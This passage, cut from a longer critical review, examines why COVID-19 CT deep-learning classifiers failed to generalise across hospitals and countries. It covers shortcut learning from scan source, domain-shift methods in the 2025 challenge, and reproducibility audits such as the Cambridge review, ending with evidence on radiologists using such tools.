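MosMedData added 616 infected training patients and no uninfected ones. Including it raised the average accuracy over all four test sets but lowered performance on the three that did not come from Moscow. Nguyen and colleagues think the networks simply learned to recognise scans from Moscow. This would have been easy because a MosMedData scan has about 42 slices and the group filled the rest of the 128-slice input with blank ones, leaving about two-thirds of it empty. Every Moscow test scan was positive, so recognising the source was enough for a perfect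 score on that test set.

### What could explain the failure

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in patients, scanning methods and diagnostic practice between countries. They don't consider it ordinary overfitting, because the networks did well on new patients from the datasets they were trained on. They suggest that the network trained on Iranian scans did worst because its controls all had normal lungs, so its training included no other lung diseases.

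Nguyen and colleagues also compare their results with the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, in which networks did better than chance at unfamiliar hospitals. Those hospitals were all American, so Nguyen and colleagues suspect that differences between countries made their own task harder. However, they mistakenly describe the earlier study as using CT scans, and the difference between X-ray and CT could matter as much as the difference between countries.

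The choice of controls can't fully explain the low AUCs. Half of the Texas controls had findings that suggested infection and half did not. If every infected patient in Texas had an opacity, a network that had learned only to detect opacities would rank those patients above the controls without such findings and at random against the rest, for an AUC of 0.75. On the Iranian scans, where every control had normal lungs, the same network's AUC would be close to 1. AUCs around 0.5 suggest that the networks had not learned even to detect opacities in a way that carried over to these scans.

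Preprocessing may have contributed. The group raised all values below −1,000 HU to that limit but describes no upper limit before rescaling to a range of 0 to 1. If each scan's own maximum was set to 1, a metal implant or dense contrast agent would change the shade of the lungs. Healthy lung at −850 HU would become 0.075 in a scan with a maximum of 1,000 HU, almost the same shade as a ground-glass opacity at −600 HU in a scan with a maximum of 3,000 HU, which would become 0.10.

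The network examined scans with more than 128 slices in overlapping blocks, and the group kept the highest COVID-19 probability from any block. A longer scan therefore had more chances of a false alarm, and scan length depends on the hospital's protocol.

The design cannot separate these causes because no two of the datasets differ in only one respect. The Iranian scans all came from Siemens machines, while the Texas scans came from three manufacturers' machines, and some Texas patients had received a contrast agent. Texas doctors ordered CT mainly when breathing got worse or to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, not as a first test for COVID-19. To measure the effect of country alone, a study would need similar patients, controls and scan settings in both countries.

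Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should expect to fine-tune a network for each hospital and again as conditions change. The study by Fallahpoor and colleagues gives some support for this, with a best accuracy from fine-tuning of 85%, on the LDCT dataset. But every hospital would need labelled scans of infected and uninfected patients before it could start fine-tuning.

### The fall from 87.68% to 56.16%

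Silva and colleagues tested their network on a different dataset from the one used to train it. When trained only on the São Paulo slices, it correctly classified 59.1% of COVID-CT's training images and 56.2% of its test images. When trained on COVID-CT and tested on São Paulo, it classified 45.3% of images correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Two networks classified the same 203 COVID-CT test images. The one trained on other COVID-CT images got 178 right (87.68%), and the one trained on data from São Paulo got 114 right (56.16%). Later papers often quote these figures as a fall, and Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models*, incorrectly describe it as a drop in the accuracy of one model.

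The networks also differed in design. The better one was the most accurate of 15 versions that Silva and colleagues compared on those 203 images, and their scores varied erratically with image size. The design used for the cross-dataset test reached only 77.3% when trained on COVID-CT. A fairer estimate of the accuracy lost by training on another dataset is therefore about 21 percentage points instead of 31.

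The São Paulo network scored 86.6% on new patients from the collection it was trained on, but only between 56% and 59% on COVID-CT. Calling every COVID-CT test image negative would have scored 51.7%.

### Networks that transferred better

Horry and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on each of four collections and tested it on the others. The collections were COVID-CT, São Paulo, an enlarged version of COVIDx-CT, and 1,245 images from an Iranian hospital, each taken from the middle of a different patient's scan. The enlarged COVIDx-CT already contained images from COVID-CT and MosMedData, so the group removed them first. It also removed all cases of other pneumonia.

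Most pairs gave accuracies between 39% and 70%, but the São Paulo and COVIDx-CT pair did much better, with an F1 score of up to 86%. Horry and colleagues attribute this to training on São Paulo, and conclude that a small, high-quality dataset can produce a more general network than a large, mixed one.

However, the reported figures imply that the network must have been trained on COVIDx-CT and tested on the São Paulo scans. The accuracy of 85.8% is midway between the sensitivity of 85.0% and the specificity of 86.7%, which requires a test set with about equal numbers of each class. The São Paulo dataset is nearly balanced, but the COVIDx-CT test set has two normal slices for every COVID-19 slice. When the network was trained on São Paulo and tested on COVIDx-CT, accuracy ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on how the group adjusted the contrast and whether it replaced the first layer with a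 texture filter.

Horry and colleagues also scored the Moscow scans with a combination of São Paulo networks. The average COVID-19 score rose with severity, from 25% for CT-0 to 96% for CT-4, which suggests the networks had learned something about opacities. However, only two Moscow patients were graded CT-4, and the group chose the combination after seeing how each network did on these scans. The average for CT-1, which covers 80% of the Moscow patients with suspected COVID-19, was only 32%.

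Suba, Parekh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Generalizability of Deep Learning Models Using Indian-COVID-19 CT Dataset*, trained four networks on the enlarged COVIDx-CT. They then collected scans from 288 infected patients at a hospital in Hyderabad and took 42 slices from each. Accuracy on these slices was 8 to 19 points lower than on the original test set. A small CNN did best, with its accuracy falling from 96% to 88%.

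This understates the loss because only the infected patients were new. The normal and pneumonia images, 62% of the total, came from the COVIDx-CT test set. The small CNN's sensitivity on COVID-19 slices dropped from 94% to 75%. The test can't measure false alarms in India because it included no uninfected Indian patients.

Some of the slices counted as missed may have shown no disease. Suba and colleagues chose slices that showed the lungs clearly, whether or not they showed disease, so a healthy-looking slice from an infected patient counted as an error if the network called it normal. They also report a sensitivity of 22% and an accuracy of 81% for ResNet-50, which are inconsistent. With that sensitivity, the accuracy could not exceed about 70%, even if the network classified all the remaining images correctly.

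Ali Ahmed, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison and ensemble of 2D and 3D approaches for COVID-19 detection*, trained a system on scans from Istanbul and Moscow, then tested it on all 305 scans in the COVID-CT-MD dataset from Tehran. The system, which averages the predictions of a 3D network and a slice-based network, classified 90.2% of the Tehran scans correctly, with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 90.8% and 0.95 in Istanbul. Alone, the 3D network reached 87.9% in Tehran and the slice-based network 79.3%, although the two had been equally accurate in Istanbul.

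The similar labels in the two datasets probably helped. Radiologists in Istanbul selected the COVID-19 scans and labelled every scan, so infected patients with normal scans were probably as rare there as in the Tehran data.

*Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans*, which compares COVNet with two 3D networks, has the hardest controls, all with other pneumonia. The networks were trained on scans from three Chinese hospitals. Their AUCs were 0.87 to 0.88 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.81 to 0.84 on 300 scans from three German hospitals. Only one network, AD3D-MIL, did significantly worse on the German scans. More than half of the German scans used a low radiation dose, while all the Chinese ones used a full dose.

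*Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, the multinational study by Harmon and colleagues that reached 90.8% accuracy, is harder to classify. Its training patients came from China, Japan and Italy, according to HospiMedica's *AI Algorithm Detects COVID-19 in Lungs by Analyzing CT Scans*, and its test patients had conditions including COVID-19, cancer and other pneumonia. Ridley, in *AI algorithm may be generalizable for spotting COVID-19*, calls the test set independent, but new patients could still come from the same hospitals. The result is therefore better evidence that the model works on a varied group of people than that it works at an unfamiliar hospital.

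An early study from Wuhan, *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia*, reported 95% accuracy per patient at its own hospital and 96% at a hospital in Qianjiang. Both hospitals are in Hubei province and were facing the same outbreak at the same time. *Assisting scalable diagnosis automatically via CT images in the combat against COVID-19* describes a network with 94.3% accuracy on an independent test set. When used at six hospitals, the network had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88.5%.

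### What the better results have in common

| Study | Training scans | Test scans | Uninfected patients also new? | Result at home | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Texas, China or Iran | The other two | Yes | AUC 0.83–0.99 | AUC 0.41–0.57 |
| Silva and colleagues | São Paulo | COVID-CT | Yes | 87% accuracy | 56–59% accuracy |
| Horry and colleagues | Enlarged COVIDx-CT | São Paulo | Yes | 99% accuracy | 81–86% accuracy |
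| Suba and colleagues, small CNN | Enlarged COVIDx-CT | Hyderabad | No | 94% sensitivity | 75% sensitivity |
| Ali Ahmed and colleagues | Istanbul and Moscow | Tehran | Yes | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.94 |
| *Performance of AI Approaches* | Three Chinese hospitals | Three German hospitals | Yes | AUC 0.87–0.88 | AUC 0.81–0.84 |

Networks transferred from Istanbul to Tehran and from China to Germany, but not from São Paulo to COVID-CT, a collection of images copied from papers and websites, so geographic distance does not explain the results. Networks did badly whether they were trained or tested on COVID-CT, probably because its images vary so much in sharpness and contrast and its two classes came from different places.

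The number of patients doesn't explain it either. Nguyen and colleagues' Chinese network trained on 1,974 patients from six hospitals and still failed elsewhere, while the networks tested in Germany trained on only 991 scans.

Differences in how the scans were prepared are a more promising explanation. The Istanbul system's 3D network and the three networks tested in Germany received only the lungs, with HU values clipped to a fixed range. Harmon and colleagues also isolated the lungs first, while Nguyen and colleagues describe neither step. These differences are consistent with the results for whole scans, but the studies differed in many other ways, and the chest X-ray experiments showed that removing everything outside the lungs does not remove all bias. A direct test would repeat the nine-network experiment with lung masks and a fixed HU range and change nothing else.

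### Training methods for domain shift

Some researchers try to train networks to be less sensitive to the source of a scan. Recent examples come from the Multi-Source COVID-19 Detection Challenge, which first ran in 2025 and in which entrants classify scans from four medical centres. *Multi Source COVID-19 Detection via Kernel-Density-based Slice Sampling*, the entry described in the section on dividing data by patient, gives the numbers of labelled scans and slices used to calculate the averages below.

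| Centre | Infected | Uninfected | Average slices per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 218 | 209 | 275 |
| 1 | 218 | 210 | 56 |
| 2 | 39 | 210 | 289 |
| 3 | 217 | 210 | 174 |

The number of slices in a scan is by itself a strong clue to where the scan came from. At centre 1 it is also linked to the diagnosis, since infected patients average 47 slices and the others 66.

*Taming Domain Shift in Multi-source CT-Scan Classification via Input-Space Standardization* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the scans more alike before the network receives them. A program finds the lungs by their darkness and crops every slice to the same box around them. It then measures how much lung each slice contains and picks eight slices spread evenly over the total amount of lung, so a scan with 56 slices and one with 289 produce the same kind of input. The network extracts features from each slice and averages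 them.

The entry won the 2025 challenge. To show why the method works, Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the average features of different centres, separately for each class. They report that the method cut this distance by 75%, but that figure compares the full method with cropping alone, which had made the centres less alike. Compared with no standardisation, the distance fell from 1.06 to 0.87 for infected patients, or 18%, and from 1.33 to 0.51 for the others.

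**A penalty for unequal performance.** Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Source COVID-19 Detection via Variance Risk Extrapolation*, change what the network tries to minimise. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. Their method, called VREx, calculates the loss Lᵢ separately for each of n centres and minimises

(L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n + λ × variance of (L₁, …, Lₙ)

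where λ sets the importance of equal performance. Suppose one network has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 at the four centres, and another has 0.25 at each. The first has the lower average, 0.20 against 0.25, so ordinary training prefers it. Its variance is 0.03, so with λ = 10 its total becomes 0.50 and the second network wins.

The penalty discourages features that help at only some centres, such as a mark that one scanner leaves on images of infected patients. It would not discourage a shortcut that works equally well at all four. The network can also reduce the penalty by getting worse at the easy centres without getting better at the hard one.

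Yuan and colleagues then trained the network further on weighted mixtures of two scans and their labels, to discourage abrupt changes in its predictions. The macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the infected and uninfected classes, was 0.96 on the validation scans. They report no run without the penalty or the mixing, so how much either contributed is unknown.

A network can also learn to predict which hospital a scan came from as a second task. In domain adversarial training, which Lee and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own approach, one part of the network learns to identify the hospital while the layers that produce the features learn to make that prediction fail. Ideally, the features then contain no information about the hospital. However, if most infected patients come from one hospital, removing that information also removes information about the disease.

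Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Based Multi-Expert Fusion for CT Image Classification*, choose a classifier for each scan according to the centre it seems to come from. They first trained a 3D network to detect COVID-19. They then froze it, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to identify the centre. This second network named the correct centre for 91% of validation scans. The original network alone classifies scans that seem to come from centre 0, because it made no errors on that centre's validation scans. For the other centres, three types of network vote.

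The 91% shows that features from the frozen layers, which had been trained only to detect COVID-19, still contained enough information to identify the centre. The diagnosis could therefore have depended on which centre a scan came from. The method also can't handle scans from a fifth hospital, because it would assign them to one of the four it was trained on.

### What a high score in the challenge means

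All four centres appear in both the training and the validation data. The organisers do not reveal which centre each test scan came from, and Bai and colleagues assume that the test scans come from the same four. The validation scores are therefore internal, despite the variety of sources. A score of 0.96 shows that one network can work on scans from four known hospitals, but the network could be recognising the hospital and applying a different rule to each, and we could not tell from the score. Nguyen and colleagues' pooled networks also did well on every dataset in their mixtures, but no better than guessing on the one left out.

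Centre 2's validation set contains 45 uninfected patients and none with COVID-19. In *Multi Source COVID-19 Detection via Kernel-Density-based Slice Sampling*, one network scored 100 there and another 49.21. The paper attributes this to a validation set made up entirely of infected patients, but its table lists only uninfected ones. Without infected patients, a network that raises no false alarms scores 100, but a single false alarm adds a second class with an F1 of zero and cuts the average F1 to about 49. The two networks may have differed by only a scan or two.

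Bai and colleagues added centre 2's 39 infected training patients to the validation set while keeping them in the training set. Their 3D network's best accuracy, 97.1%, is therefore partly based on scans it had trained on. The effect on the total is small, because even if the network got all 39 right, its accuracy on the other 308 scans was 96.8%. The effect on centre 2's results is much larger, because all of its infected validation patients were also in the training set.

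They also found that one training entry listed as a single scan was a folder of dozens of scans, and they corrected the count of uninfected training patients at centre 0 from 165 to 230. Entrants who did not open the folder trained on different data from those who did.

The labelled data would allow a stricter test, in which entrants train on three centres, test on the fourth and repeat until each centre has been left out once. The result for centre 2 would be imprecise because it has only 39 infected patients, but the other three centres have more than 200 each. None of the four challenge papers reports this experiment, although it would show directly whether standardised inputs or the VREx penalty help at a new hospital.

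### Private data in STOIC2021

*The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that guarded against tuning models on the test data. Teams developed their methods on the public scans. The finalists then submitted their training code, and the organisers used it to train models on scans from 9,724 patients, most of them never released. Six of the eight submissions trained successfully.

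The task was to predict severe COVID-19, defined as death or the need for a breathing tube within a month, and the winning model distinguished severe from non-severe cases with an AUC of 0.815. Every finalist's model did better when trained on the larger set than on the public scans alone, which is good evidence that the extra patients helped. All the scans came from the same French hospitals, so the challenge did not test how well the models work at other hospitals.

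## Reproducing a published result

Other researchers can check a published accuracy only if they can rebuild the network or get a copy of it. When they cannot confirm a result, they often call it irreproducible, which can mean three things. The paper may leave out a step that others need. The description may be complete, but a rerun on the same data gives a different score. Or the score may be right for the original data but not hold for new patients.

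*Image based prognosis in head and neck cancer using convolutional neural networks* uses a similar division, which it credits to McDermott and colleagues. They separate technical reproducibility (a full description, the data and the code), statistical reproducibility (measures of uncertainty) and generalizability (results on external data).

Direct attempts to test COVID-19 CT networks in these ways are scarce:

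| Problem | Test that would expose it | Attempts on COVID-19 CT |
|---|---|---|
| The paper omits a necessary step | Rebuild the network from the paper alone | Apparently none; reviewers have only checked the text |
| The same data and method give another score | Rerun the original code with the original split | None exact; one with a different split |
| The score does not hold on new data | Run the same design on other patients | At least 13 reruns of four designs |

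The last count is a minimum, because groups often run an older network for comparison without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

### Reruns of published CT networks

Altaf and colleagues came closest to an exact rerun. They kept Pham's settings but split the images more strictly, which lowered the best accuracy from 96.2% to 75.9%.

They copied the higher figure from Pham's paper and did not report rerunning the experiment with a random split. However, their best network reached 94.7% when every test image had a lookalike in the training data, so Pham's score was probably repeatable. That score did not measure accuracy on unfamiliar images.

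The random division also affected the finding on data augmentation. Pham had reported that augmentation lowered accuracy by up to 15.8%, which could discourage others from using it. Under the stricter division, the same augmentation raised accuracy for 11 of the 14 networks, though the gain for DenseNet-201 was negligible. Augmentation probably makes it harder for a network to memorise training images, which lowers the score only if the test set contains near-identical ones. The new result is weak evidence that augmentation helps, because the group also trained for ten passes instead of six, and every gain was smaller than the spread between folds.

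Several groups have run published CT network designs on scans from their own patients, usually to compare them with a new design. *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans* collects such results for COVNet and DeCoVNet. The last row of the table shows that paper's own results.

| Data | Classes | COVNet accuracy | DeCoVNet accuracy | Accuracy of the group's own network |
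|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 patients | COVID-19, healthy | 93.8% | 90.3% | 97.1% |
| 309 patients | COVID-19, everything else | Not tested | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| 734 patients | COVID-19, H1N1 influenza, other pneumonia, healthy | 68.8% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| 707 patients | COVID-19, H1N1 influenza, other pneumonia | 68.2% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| 600 test scans | COVID-19, other pneumonia | 76.6% | 75.1% | None |

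Another group reported only sensitivity, with 89.8% for COVNet, 91.1% for DeCoVNet and 95.6% for its own network. The 13 reruns also include one of AD3D-MIL and one of the NASNet-based network that Parsarad and colleagues tested in Isfahan.

Whenever a group compared its own network with others, its own scored highest. The new designs may have been better, but groups also have reason to tune their own network carefully and run a rival's with its default settings. The one comparison in which the group had no network of its own found no significant difference between COVNet, DeCoVNet and AD3D-MIL. The rows are also hard to compare, because guessing gives 50% accuracy with two equal classes and 25% with four.

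These networks also show how much an unreported intensity range can matter. COVNet's preprocessing keeps values from −1250 to 250 HU, while AD3D-MIL's keeps −1024 to 600 HU. After rescaling to 0–1, healthy lung at −850 HU becomes 0.27 for COVNet, and a ground-glass opacity at −600 HU becomes 0.26 for AD3D-MIL. If a paper omits the range and another group guesses wrong, the trained network may receive healthy lung at the brightness it learned to associate with ground-glass opacity.

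### What 320 papers left out

The 500- and 2,000-image thresholds described earlier come from a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by a team led by the University of Cambridge, with Michael Roberts as first author. The review covers machine-learning models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 2,150 |
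| Relevant by title and abstract | 415 |
| Read in full | 320 |
| Kept for detailed review | 62 |
| Judged fit for clinical use | 0 |

An earlier preprint of the review gives 61 papers in the detailed stage, so both numbers circulate.

Of the 320 papers, 254 used deep learning. The reviewers checked these against CLAIM, a reporting checklist for artificial intelligence in medical imaging, and chose eight of its items as the minimum needed to repeat a study. They rejected 215 papers for missing at least one item, and 110 of those missed three or more. Three gaps were the most common:

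- 132 papers (61%) did not adequately explain how the researchers selected the final model. A reader can't tell whether they used the test data to choose it.
- 125 (58%) did not adequately describe preprocessing, such as resizing, cropping and the rescaling of values.
- 105 (49%) lacked details of training, such as the learning rate or the penalty that the network minimised.

The 62 remaining papers were better documented, but the reviewers rated 55 of them as having a high risk of bias in at least one of PROBAST's four areas, and the other seven as unclear in at least one. Only six had a low risk of bias in how they chose their patients. Forty-eight papers had only internal validation. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of them tested on data that included its own training sets.

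Thirteen papers published their code, and seven of those also released the trained weights. Of the 37 papers that used only deep learning, 30 did not test how sensitive the results were to changes in the data or method, and 26 did not describe the patients in each part of the data split.

The University of Cambridge announced that none of more than 300 published models was suitable for diagnosis, which goes further than the review's evidence. The reviewers rejected 258 papers at the documentation stage without assessing them in detail, so some of those networks may have worked well. The review does show that readers could not have told this from the papers.

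The review also covers only papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020, and only 18 of the 62 used deep learning to diagnose patients from CT. The reviewers judged each paper by its text, even if they could have found a missing detail in the linked code. They acknowledge that this excluded several high-quality papers from *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. Papers that used older machine-learning methods had to meet a lower standard, a score of 6 out of 36 on a different checklist, so the pass rates don't show which kind of research was better documented.

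### Other reviews, and whether practice improved

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as the literature grew. The third update, with a search up to 1 July 2020, included 232 models, 75 of which diagnosed COVID-19 from images. The reviewers rated all 232 as having a high or unclear risk of bias. They often found that the controls were unrepresentative or that the model was likely to be overfitted.

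The fourth and final update is much larger, with 731 models and validations, but it contains little about CT diagnosis. Laboratory tests were widely available by then, so Wynants and colleagues assessed only prognostic models, which predict who will become infected or seriously ill. They rated 545 of 606 as having a high risk of bias and 29 as having a low risk. Of the 381 new models, 262 were published without the underlying equation.

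Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, found 463 imaging papers from 2020 and scored the maturity of the 437 that were not reviews. They rated almost 70% as low and 12 (2.7%) as high. This is consistent with the Cambridge result, because a high score meant that a paper met much higher standards than the rest, which is a lower bar than being ready for clinical use. Average scores were higher for CT papers than for X-ray papers (2.1 against 1.3), and higher for papers on prognosis than for those on diagnosis (2.5 against 1.5).

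Of the six high-scoring papers on diagnosis, five had released their code and none had released their data. The paper behind CC-CCII, which Born and colleagues classed under prognosis, released both, but He and colleagues later had to remove 45% of the slices from its data.

Costa, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan*, examined the 100 most cited peer-reviewed papers. Code had been released for 33 of them, including 11 of the top 25. The reviewers did not rank the papers by accuracy, because so many used image collections assembled by their own researchers that the scores were not comparable.

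No later review appears to have repeated the Cambridge audit on COVID-19 CT papers published after 2020, so whether practice improved has to be judged from neighbouring fields. *Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis*, published in 2023, examined 80 papers from one imaging journal and found that five (6%) had released their code and 35 had used public data. The code release rate was 21% in the Cambridge review and 33% among the most cited papers, but these rates can't be read as a trend. The Cambridge reviewers had already removed the poorly documented papers, and widely cited papers may be cited partly because their code is available.

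*A survey of transformer-based architectures in medical image analysis*, a more recent review of a newer type of network, reports that some groups publish their code and trained weights, while a significant proportion do not. The clearest sign of improvement is the falling share of Alzheimer's studies with a high risk of leakage, although that comparison starts from only three early papers.

The reviews do not count retractions, so there is no good estimate of how many of these papers have been retracted. An inflated score is not necessarily grounds for retraction if the paper openly describes a random split. Altaf and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to invalidate Pham's study and thanked Pham for providing the code.

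Citations have not reliably separated strong papers from weak ones. Born and colleagues found that a paper's monthly citations correlated only weakly with its maturity score (0.12) and more strongly with the number of months since publication (0.35).

### Why the results were so hard to check

Speed was one cause. Of the 86 papers with known submission dates in the review by Costa and colleagues, 60 were submitted to journals in the first half of 2020, when few images of infected patients were available. Journals often published these papers very quickly. James Rudd, one of the senior researchers on the Cambridge review, told the University of Cambridge that "some publications were no doubt rushed". Speed can't explain everything, because researchers still described random splits and incomplete methods years later.

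Medicine and machine learning also have different standards of evidence. PROBAST calls for testing a medical model on external data. Machine learning researchers commonly split one dataset at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, as Pham did. Altaf and colleagues defend that protocol as reasonable when the images are a representative random sample, and blame the way COVID-CT was assembled. By medical standards, the protocol would be too weak even with better images, because it doesn't test how the model performs at other hospitals.

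IEEE Spectrum reports that 23% of papers on machine learning for health used more than one dataset to confirm their results, compared with 80% in computer vision and 58% in language processing. Privacy rules make medical data harder to obtain. Only 40 of the 100 papers examined by Costa and colleagues had a co-author from a hospital, health institute or health department, even with a generous definition of those affiliations.

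A public benchmark can also mislead a whole field when no single group has done anything wrong. Suppose 50 groups each test one network on the same 203 images from COVID-CT, and every network has a true accuracy of 85%. The standard deviation from chance alone is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 203) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

If the networks' errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 90%. The group that trained it is the most likely to publish, and the next groups will try to beat its score. Real networks trained on the same images make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. Testing on a fresh set of images would reveal the effect, and this is one reason the Cambridge reviewers warned against relying on a single public dataset.

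Datasets also change while keeping the same name, as COVID-CT and CC-CCII did. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, describe the same difficulty with a well-known network for detecting diabetic eye disease. The original code was not available, so they wrote their own. They trained the network on different images and used another copy of the test set because the original was no longer available. Their results did not match the published ones, but there were too many differences to tell which was responsible.

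### Random variation between runs

Two runs of the same code can give different scores if the random seed differs, as He and colleagues found with their own networks. Altaf and colleagues trained each of their 14 networks three times and tested it on the same images, each of which had a lookalike in the training data. The standard deviation of a network's accuracy ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points.

The test set had about 75 images, so one image was worth 1.3 points. That was the whole difference between ResNet-101, which came first, and DenseNet-201, which came second. Both had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

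2.3 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.9 points

Repeating the experiment could easily change the ranking of these two networks. Reporting only the best of five runs raises a network's score by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, which is 2.7 points here.

The choice of training patients also affects the score. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network on chest X-rays and obtained an AUC of 0.76, but only 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. One way they investigated the gap was to redraw the training set 200 times. Unlike a single split, this can show whether the first score was typical or lucky. Repeated training takes a lot of computing for a 3D CT network, but even five or ten repetitions would give some idea of the spread.

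### What a paper should release

Public models let other people find errors. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public model that predicted deaths from COVID-19 with an accuracy of 0.878 on its developers' data and only about 0.5 on an external dataset. A group that wants others to be able to check its CT network should release:

- the exact version of each dataset, or a saved copy where the licence allows, because a name and a link are not enough;
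- the list of patients in the training, validation and test sets, using codes in place of names;
- the preprocessing code, including the HU range, the resizing and the lung segmentation program;
- the training code, with the software versions, the random seeds, the number of passes and the rule for stopping;
- the trained weights and the cut-off for a positive result, so that others can test the original network without retraining it;
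- the score and true label for each test patient, which would let readers recalculate every metric and confidence interval;
- the results of all repeated runs, including the poor ones.

Hospitals often can't publish the scans, but they can release the code and weights, or run other groups' code on their private data, as the STOIC2021 organisers did. Trained weights can sometimes reveal information about the training patients, so a hospital may need to check for this before releasing them.

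Three guidelines now cover much of this, but they have different purposes. CLAIM, updated in 2024, is a reporting checklist for imaging studies. It covers how the researchers prepared the images, set the starting weights, trained the network and chose the final model. It also covers the level at which the training and test data are separate, such as image, patient or hospital. Reporting that level would expose most slice-level splits.

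TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, replaced the TRIPOD statement of 2015. It has 27 main items and applies to any clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or a neural network. The items include reporting whether a study protocol, the data and the code are available.

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging a study, not for writing one up. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI in full and still do badly on PROBAST+AI, for example if it clearly reports an unsuitable control group.

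None of the three can force a group to share anything. A paper can satisfy TRIPOD+AI's item on code by stating that the code is not available. Journals could make sharing a condition of publication, with exceptions for patient data, and ask a reviewer to run the code before the paper appears.

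## Judging readiness for use with patients

A program with a reproducible score on stored scans may still be no help to a hospital. Its value depends on what staff do with the result and whether they would have done the same without it. A hospital therefore has to decide what the program is for, because each use needs a different comparison:

- For triage, the program reads the scan before a doctor does, and staff isolate or test the flagged patients first. The comparison is with what staff would do while waiting for a laboratory result.
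- As a second reader, the program shows its result to the radiologist who makes the diagnosis. The comparison is between the radiologist's diagnoses with and without it.
- For severity scoring, the patient already has a diagnosis, and the program measures the affected lung or predicts the course of the illness. The comparison is with a radiologist's estimate and the patient's record.

The best evidence would come from a prospective study in which researchers finalize the program and the analysis plan, then enrol every eligible patient who arrives. Radiologists would have the usual clinical record, and the researchers would measure an effect on care, such as the time taken to isolate an infected patient. None of the programs below has all of this evidence.

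### Why agreement with RT-PCR has a ceiling

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are infected, and RT-PCR detects 280 of them with no false positives. A CT program that diagnosed all 1,000 patients correctly would disagree with RT-PCR about 120 of them. Measured against RT-PCR, its accuracy would be 88% and its specificity 83% (600 of 720). A program that repeated every RT-PCR error would score 100% on both. Agreement with RT-PCR can't show that a program is better than RT-PCR, because every disagreement counts against the program. To show that, researchers would need further evidence of who was infected, such as repeated swabs, later antibody tests or the course of the illness.

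Ikenoue, Kataoka and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19*, estimated the size of this effect for Ali-M3, a program from Alibaba. Measured against RT-PCR, its specificity was 68.3% and its AUC 0.797. When they allowed for infections that RT-PCR had missed, specificity rose to 81.3% and AUC to 0.865, while sensitivity stayed at 80.6%. These figures imply that RT-PCR detects about 80% of infected patients, the top of the range they cite. The unchanged sensitivity also implies that Ali-M3 detects the same share of the patients RT-PCR misses as of those it catches, which nobody has checked.

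A program can be useful without being more accurate than RT-PCR. In early 2020 it could have helped by giving an answer hours sooner, but a study has to measure that benefit directly.

### Radiologists with and without the program

*Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* describes a Wuhan group's test of its system on 27 consecutive patients scanned on 5 February 2020. A radiologist with 30 years' experience took an average of 116 seconds per patient and diagnosed viral pneumonia in 16 of them. The system flagged all 16 and two others, one because of scar tissue and one because of a normal stomach bubble. Ten days later, the same radiologist read the scans again with the system's results on the screen. No diagnosis changed, and the average reading time fell by 65%, to about 41 seconds.

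Some of the time saved may come from the radiologists having already seen the scans. The study can't rule this out because nobody read the scans twice without the system. The researchers had also loaded the system's results in advance. The system needed about 41 seconds per patient, so a radiologist who had to wait for it would have saved only about 30% of the time.

The study can't show that diagnoses improved either, because the radiologist's own opinion was the reference. Laboratory tests confirmed COVID-19 in eight of the 16 patients, and the researchers could not follow up the other eight. With so few patients, the 95% intervals are wide, at 81–100% for sensitivity and 52–95% for specificity.

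In *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network's predictions made radiologists more accurate. Six radiologists read scans from 119 patients with COVID-19 or other pneumonia, then read them again at least a day later with the network's predictions. Their average accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, about six more correct diagnoses per reader. Sensitivity rose from 79% to 88% and specificity from 88% to 91%.

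The radiologists knew only each patient's age. Among all 1,186 patients, 51% of those with other pneumonia had a raised white blood cell count, compared with 2% of those with COVID-19. A radiologist with the patient's record would have known this count, which might have helped as much as the network did.

The network's accuracy also fell from 96% on these 119 patients to 87% on patients from other hospitals, and the radiologists did not repeat the experiment with those patients. Even the 87% is doubtful evidence, because all the COVID-19 patients in the second test came from one Chinese hospital and all the others from one American hospital.

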